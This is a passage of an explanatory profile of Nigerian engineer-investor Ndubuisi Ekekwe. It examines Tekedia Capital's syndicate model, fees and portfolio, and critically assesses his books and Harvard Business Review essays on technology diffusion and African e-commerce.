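1. The member pays $1,000 to join. This gives access to four investment cycles, or to 12 months of deals if Tekedia Capital runs fewer than four cycles in that time.
2. A small team at Tekedia Capital finds and checks start-ups, sometimes with advice from members who know the industry.
3. Members choose which of these companies to back, with a minimum of $10,000 for each.
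4. Tekedia Capital combines their money into one investment, usually of between $70,000 and $700,000.

At the minimum stake, seven members would be enough for the smallest of these investments, and 70 for the largest.

Syndicates usually set up a separate company for each deal, known as a special purpose vehicle (SPV). The SPV owns the shares in the start-up, and the members own the SPV. The start-up then has one new shareholder instead of dozens. Tekedia Capital probably works this way too, although Ekekwe did not describe its vehicle in the interview.

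Members normally get money back only when the SPV sells its shares, either to a later investor or to a company buying the start-up. This can take many years. If the start-up fails, members lose what they put in.

#### What a member pays

Tekedia Capital also takes 20% carried interest. Carta's *What is a syndicate?* explains that carried interest is normally a share of the profit from a successful exit. Techpoint Africa describes Tekedia Capital's as 20% "of the invested amount", which is probably a mistake, as it would mean $2,000 on a $10,000 stake even if the start-up failed.

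The table shows the outcome for a member who paid the $1,000 fee once and put $10,000 into one company, if the carry is 20% of profit. It excludes tax and the cost of running the SPV.

| Value of the stake when sold | Carry | Member receives | Gain or loss after the $1,000 fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $0 | −$11,000 |
| $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 | −$1,000 |
| $11,250 | $250 | $11,000 | $0 |
| $30,000 | $4,000 | $26,000 | +$15,000 |

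The stake has to grow by 12.5% before this member breaks even. The joining fee matters less to someone who invests more. Over four stakes of $10,000, it comes to 2.5% of the money invested, close to the one-off 2% management fee in Carta's example.

How losses are treated can matter more than the fee. Suppose a member puts $10,000 into each of two companies, and one fails while the other triples in value. The overall profit is $10,000, so a 20% carry on it would be $2,000. But syndicates commonly calculate carry separately for each deal, in which case the member would owe $4,000 on the successful company, with no reduction for the failure. A prospective member would want to know which method Tekedia Capital uses.

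#### Which companies it has backed

Ekekwe told Techpoint Africa that he looked for young technology companies that need people and operations on the ground in Africa, not businesses that someone in Silicon Valley could automate. He also wanted to understand each founder's motives and know whether the founder would "stop picking calls" after receiving $300,000. The syndicate has since widened its scope and now describes itself as investing in companies around the world, according to StartupList Africa's directory entry *Tekedia Capital*.

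News reports and investment directories name at least ten companies it has backed. Techpoint Africa mentions Mecho Autotech, the helicopter-booking service Vetifly and the online checkout company OurPass. Leadership adds Touch and Pay, Mintyn, Kladot and Bitmama. StartupList Africa adds the artificial intelligence company Rulebase, the agricultural company Winich Farms and Zeeh Africa.

Some of Tekedia Capital's investments are better documented than others. Digest Africa's *Tekedia Capital* lists investments in Mecho Autotech in July 2021 and OurPass in September 2021. Startup Intros' *Tekedia Capital* lists a $2 million round for Mecho in February 2022, which also included Y Combinator, the American start-up programme, and a $2 million round for Bitmama in September 2022. The evidence for Vetifly, Touch and Pay, Mintyn and Kladot is an interview with Ekekwe and an article announcing a Tekedia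 funding cycle, so it may come from Tekedia itself.

These sums also combine the money from all investors. Tekedia Capital's share of Bitmama's round could have been quite small, because two lead investors and 16 other named backers also took part.

The only large figure for Tekedia Capital's own investments is Tekedia's report that it invested $3.5 million in the second quarter of 2021. At the usual maximum of $700,000 per company, that would have required at least five deals in three months, soon after the launch. This is possible, since Ekekwe later spoke of up to ten investments, but the directories do not confirm it.

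The directories disagree on basic facts. StartupList Africa counts at least seven African companies, while PipeSeed's *Tekedia Capital* counts more than eight start-ups. TeaserClub's *Tekedia Capital* counts 15 transactions, which could include several investments in the same company. PipeSeed places the head office in Pittsburgh, TeaserClub in Sheridan, Wyoming, and Digest Africa in California. Digest Africa puts the staff at ten or fewer, which fits Ekekwe's description of a small team.

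Tekedia Capital's latest deal listed on StartupList Africa was in September 2025. PipeSeed lists no exits, though directories can miss small private sales. Five years is not long for an investment in a very young company, but many of the members who joined in 2021 probably still don't know whether they have made any money.

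## What do his books and essays argue about technology in Africa?

Ekekwe was writing about how technology reaches poorer countries years before he opened a business school or invested in start-ups. He began contributing to Harvard Business Review in 2009, and his first edited book, about chips, nanotechnology and national policy, came out in 2010. By 2015 he had turned to entrepreneurs and the conditions that make their companies succeed or fail.

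Much of this work concerns technology diffusion, the spread of a technology from its place of origin to other firms, sectors and countries. A country can use a technology widely without being able to make it. If thousands of clinics import a malaria test that nobody in the country knows how to make, they will go without it whenever the country runs short of dollars. Ekekwe has mostly been interested in helping local people reach the point where they can design, make or adapt the technology themselves.

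### The book on nanotechnology and chips

IGI Global published *Nanotechnology and Microelectronics: Global Diffusion, Economics and Policy* in June 2010, with Ekekwe as sole editor. Nanotechnology is the making and use of structures measured in nanometres, or billionths of a metre. It overlaps with microelectronics because the smallest features on advanced chips were only tens of nanometres wide by 2010.

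The book has 538 pages. An online index entry for *Nanotechnology and Microelectronics* counts 23 documents, which may include a preface and other short items as well as chapters. They cover technology transfer, law, education, the environment, national policy and business clusters, a subject Ekekwe took up again in the African Institution of Technology's 2014 mapping project. A library catalogue entry for *Nanotechnology and microelectronics global diffusion, economics and policy* describes the theme as helping developing nations to adopt these technologies. (The entry also gives Ekekwe's birth year as 1973, two years earlier than the usual date.)

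Other people wrote most of the book, and not all of it is about poor countries. Cristina Martinez-Fernandez contributed a study of manufacturers in South-West Sydney, outlying suburbs far from the city's main concentration of research and business services. She found that informal networks between firms and universities made the firms more aware of nanotechnology and more willing to invest in it. Her study illustrates how technology can spread unevenly even within a rich city. However, firms already interested in nanotechnology may have been more likely to join the networks, and firms willing to invest may not go on to use the technology.

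Ekekwe makes his own case most clearly in a journal article, *Nanotechnology and Microelectronics: The Science, Trends and Global Diffusion* (2011), which seems to be a version of his chapter in the book. He wrote that world output was flat for many centuries, then grew as technology spread to more economies. He expected nanotechnology and microelectronics to drive other industries in the same way, and concluded that a country's technological capability would determine how well it could compete.

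The history is broadly right, although it fits income per person better than total output, which grew slowly with population. The conclusion about individual countries is harder to support, because technology can make the whole world richer without every country needing to produce it. Africa's experience with mobile phones is an example. According to GIGA, a German research institute, investment in mobile broadband brought many more Africans online, and a new wave of local start-ups then built services on those connections. The start-ups did not need an African chip industry.

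Ekekwe's argument is stronger if "capability" includes designing and adapting products as well as manufacturing chips. A chip factory can cost billions of dollars, more than most African countries can afford. A small team can design a circuit board around imported chips for far less, and Ekekwe set up Fasmicro as this kind of business.

*Ndubuisi Ekekwe*, one of the publisher's later author notes, says the book won the IGI Global 2010 "Book of The Year" award. As the name indicates, the prize came from the book's own publisher, presumably for titles on its own list, so it is much weaker evidence of the book's standing than a prize from a scholarly society. IGI Global's sales page for the book includes two endorsements and the citation indexes that cover it, but not the award. It is unclear how the publisher chose the winner, or from how many books.

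### The second volume and the Dangote book

Ekekwe edited his other academic collection, *Disruptive Technologies, Innovation and Global Redesign: Emerging Implications*, with Nazrul Islam, a researcher at Aberystwyth and Middlesex universities in Britain. IGI Global published it in 2012. The two also wrote a chapter together, *Disruptive Technologies, Innovation and Global Redesign* (2012), with Islam as first author.

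According to the publisher's summary of *Disruptive Technologies, Innovation and Global Redesign*, electronic links have made the world's economies so interdependent that a disruption in one market affects the rest. New, more agile firms then set the standard, and established firms have to change their business models or reinvent themselves. This is a looser use of "disruptive" than that of Clayton Christensen, the Harvard scholar who popularised the term. For him, a disruptive product typically starts out cheaper and worse than its rivals, wins customers whom the leading firms neglect, and improves until it takes those firms' main market. The summary is about competition in general and does not mention Africa.

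The author notes also list two earlier books by Ekekwe, on electrochemistry and microelectronics, without titles. He later wrote a book on the business methods of Aliko Dangote, the Nigerian industrialist best known for cement. That book is closer to his management teaching than to his engineering.

### Why African online shops lose money

Ekekwe makes his most detailed argument about start-ups in "The Challenges Facing E-Commerce Start-ups in Africa", which he wrote for Harvard Business Review. It had appeared by 29 March 2015, when TimesLIVE published a shorter version, *Web businesses' uphill battle to make it in Africa* (2015). Techpoint Africa carries the full text as *These are the Challenges Facing E-commerce in Africa*, and a blog reposted it as *Distrust eCommerce Businesses Africa* (2021).

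He began with his own failures. In 2010 his company, presumably Fasmicro, created an app store, and then a larger local one because Google's store had restrictions in Africa. It later opened a crowdfunding platform and a shop selling electronics design kits from the American chip companies Altera and Microchip. The businesses had "flashes of success" but constantly needed new money, so he closed them. This is also the most specific account of what the company did in its early years.

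Ekekwe argued that entrepreneurs usually copied a foreign business model that depended on services many African countries lacked. Amazon and eBay could rely on the US postal system, while African online shops had to run their own delivery motorbikes. Well-off customers feared online fraud and would not share their card details, so some shops accepted cash on delivery. This helps the customer, but the shop bears the cost of the trip if the customer refuses the parcel.

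Data was expensive too. Ekekwe estimated that watching a three-hour online lecture in Congo would use $50 of prepaid internet access. The video company Irokotv earned most of its revenue from Africans living abroad. Because languages, cultures and payment systems differed, a company needed a separate site for each country, which raised its costs. He also wrote that fewer than 30% of people in Chad, Niger and Burkina Faso could read.

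Online shops also had to compete with street traders and open markets, many of which paid no tax. Ekekwe's example was Rwanda's 18% value-added tax (VAT). If a registered shop and an informal trader both sell an item for $100, the trader keeps all of it, while the shop keeps about $85 and owes the rest in tax. The real gap is often smaller, because a registered shop can normally reclaim the VAT it paid on its stock and an informal trader cannot. The trader has a large advantage mainly when the goods went untaxed throughout the supply chain.

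His main example of the result was Jumia, an online retailer in Nigeria with more than 1,500 staff. It had recently raised $150 million at a valuation of $555 million. Jumia had net revenue of $28 million and losses of $32 million, according to figures he took from the 2014 stock-market listing of Rocket Internet, the German company behind it.

Ekekwe argued that an African e-commerce company could lead its market and still lose money. Only 3,186 companies in Africa, across all industries, had revenue above $50 million, so a start-up with $100 million could outspend nearly all its rivals and quickly win the largest market share. But it would then have to build the market itself, in places where few people were online and many could not read. He thought African e-commerce could eventually be very profitable if governments improved the post, roads, broadband and schools, made trade between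 countries easier and set up a continent-wide system for prosecuting fraud.

Later evidence supports him on profits. Nanyang Technological University's *The growing pains of e-commerce business in Africa* cites a 2017 report by Disrupt Africa, a website covering start-ups, which found that fewer than 30% of the continent's e-commerce start-ups were profitable. Many of the largest companies were still losing money after more than a decade. The objection that young retailers often lose money while they grow is much weaker now than in 2015, when it was reasonable because Jumia was only three years old.

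It is harder to tell which of the obstacles he names caused the losses. Low literacy in Chad or Niger cannot explain much of a loss made in Nigeria. Delivery costs and distrust are more convincing explanations, because they affect nearly every order. Some companies may also have spent too much on winning customers. A minority of the start-ups made money, so the obstacles were serious but did not make profit impossible.

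### Why a shortage of dollars might help local firms

Sixteen months later Ekekwe was much more optimistic. *Why African Entrepreneurship Is Booming* (Harvard Business Review, 11 July 2016) opens with a painter in Ovim, Ekekwe's home village. Nigeria's currency controls had stopped the painter from importing raw materials and nearly ruined his business. He then developed a quick-drying, odourless paint from local materials, and Ekekwe invested in it.

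*Entrepreneurship in Africa Is Booming and changing the continent* (2016), a lightly edited reprint, contains the rest of Ekekwe's argument. When commodity prices collapsed, African countries earned fewer dollars and their currencies weakened, so imports became expensive or impossible to get. Meanwhile, African professionals who had lost their jobs in America and Europe during the Great Recession had gone home, found few vacancies and started companies. Cloud computing and open-source software made starting a company cheaper. Banks and manufacturers that could no longer afford foreign technology therefore had local suppliers. Ekekwe named two financial software companies, AppZone in Lagos and Craft Silicon in Nairobi, that were expanding across the continent as a result.

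Suppose, using invented figures, that a Nigerian bank can buy foreign software for $100,000 a year or a local product for 25 million naira. At 200 naira to the dollar, the foreign software is cheaper, at 20 million naira. If the naira weakens to 300 to the dollar, the foreign software costs 30 million naira, and the local product is cheaper even though it has not improved.

The local company's advantage depends on how much of its spending is in dollars. If it spends $20,000 a year on foreign cloud services, the same fall in the naira adds 2 million naira to its costs. It can pass on the whole increase and still charge less than its foreign rival. A company that mostly assembles imported parts would gain very little. This is a difficulty for Ekekwe's argument, because the cloud services and computing equipment he credited with helping African entrepreneurs are often imported.

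The painter's success does not show that currency controls were good for small businesses overall, because other small manufacturers faced the same shortage, and those who found no local substitute probably closed. Ekekwe's comparison of two banks has a similar weakness. He wrote that Barclays was leaving Africa because it could not compete, while Equity Bank in Kenya flourished. But Barclays was shrinking its whole international business at the time, and British rules made its African bank expensive to own.

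Research by the Oxford Internet Institute on digital businesses in three African cities supports part of his argument. Many entrepreneurs were running sustainable companies, often with business models unlike those in richer countries. Most relied on local customers and knowledge. Like the companies in his examples that sell to banks, many sold to other businesses, because individual consumers were rarely willing to pay for software. But most of the companies grew slowly and stayed small, often with three to 20 employees. They fell far short of the "golden era" he predicted and provided too few jobs to transform a continent of 1.2 billion people.

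Ekekwe also had an interest in the outcome. His byline identified him as chairman of Fasmicro Group, which would benefit if African businesses bought less from abroad. Tekedia Institute and Tekedia Capital have since increased that interest.

The two Harvard articles contradict each other less than they seem to. In 2015 Ekekwe criticised companies that copied foreign shops and had to deliver parcels to individual consumers, and in 2016 he praised companies that designed products for local needs, many of them for business customers. Software for banks can be delivered without a postal service and crosses borders more easily than parcels.

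His view of government changed, though. In 2015 he thought e-commerce would become profitable only after African leaders had fixed the conditions it operated in. A year later he expected entrepreneurs to make progress during "government stasis". He had also come to think that the shortage of imports would encourage invention, whereas the 2010 book was largely about how to bring technology into poorer countries. But the 2016 argument strengthens his earlier one about national capability, because a country that can make or adapt its own technology has an alternative when it cannot pay for imports.

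In March 2018 he wrote for the magazine about whether African start-ups could succeed against Facebook and Google. Those two companies are a hard test for his currency argument because they charge most users nothing, so a weak naira does not make their services more expensive for them. A local rival could gain some advertisers, who do have to pay, but it would still have to persuade users to leave a free service that their friends already use. Local knowledge and a physical presence would probably help it more than exchange rates, and by 2021 Ekekwe was looking for both in the start-ups he backed.

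### Artificial intelligence

A limited search found no dated essay, talk or interview in which Ekekwe gives his views on AI or its risks, though he may well have expressed some.

Ekekwe's website, Tekedia, covered AI safety in September 2026, when it published Samuel Nwite's *OpenAI Calls for Global AI Safety Standards* (2026), a news report on the company's proposals for international cooperation. The report includes OpenAI's warning that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, could make them harder for people to control. These are OpenAI's views as Nwite reported them, and Ekekwe's ownership of the site does not mean that he shares them. Tekedia also sells AI consulting, so he has a commercial interest in African companies adopting AI.
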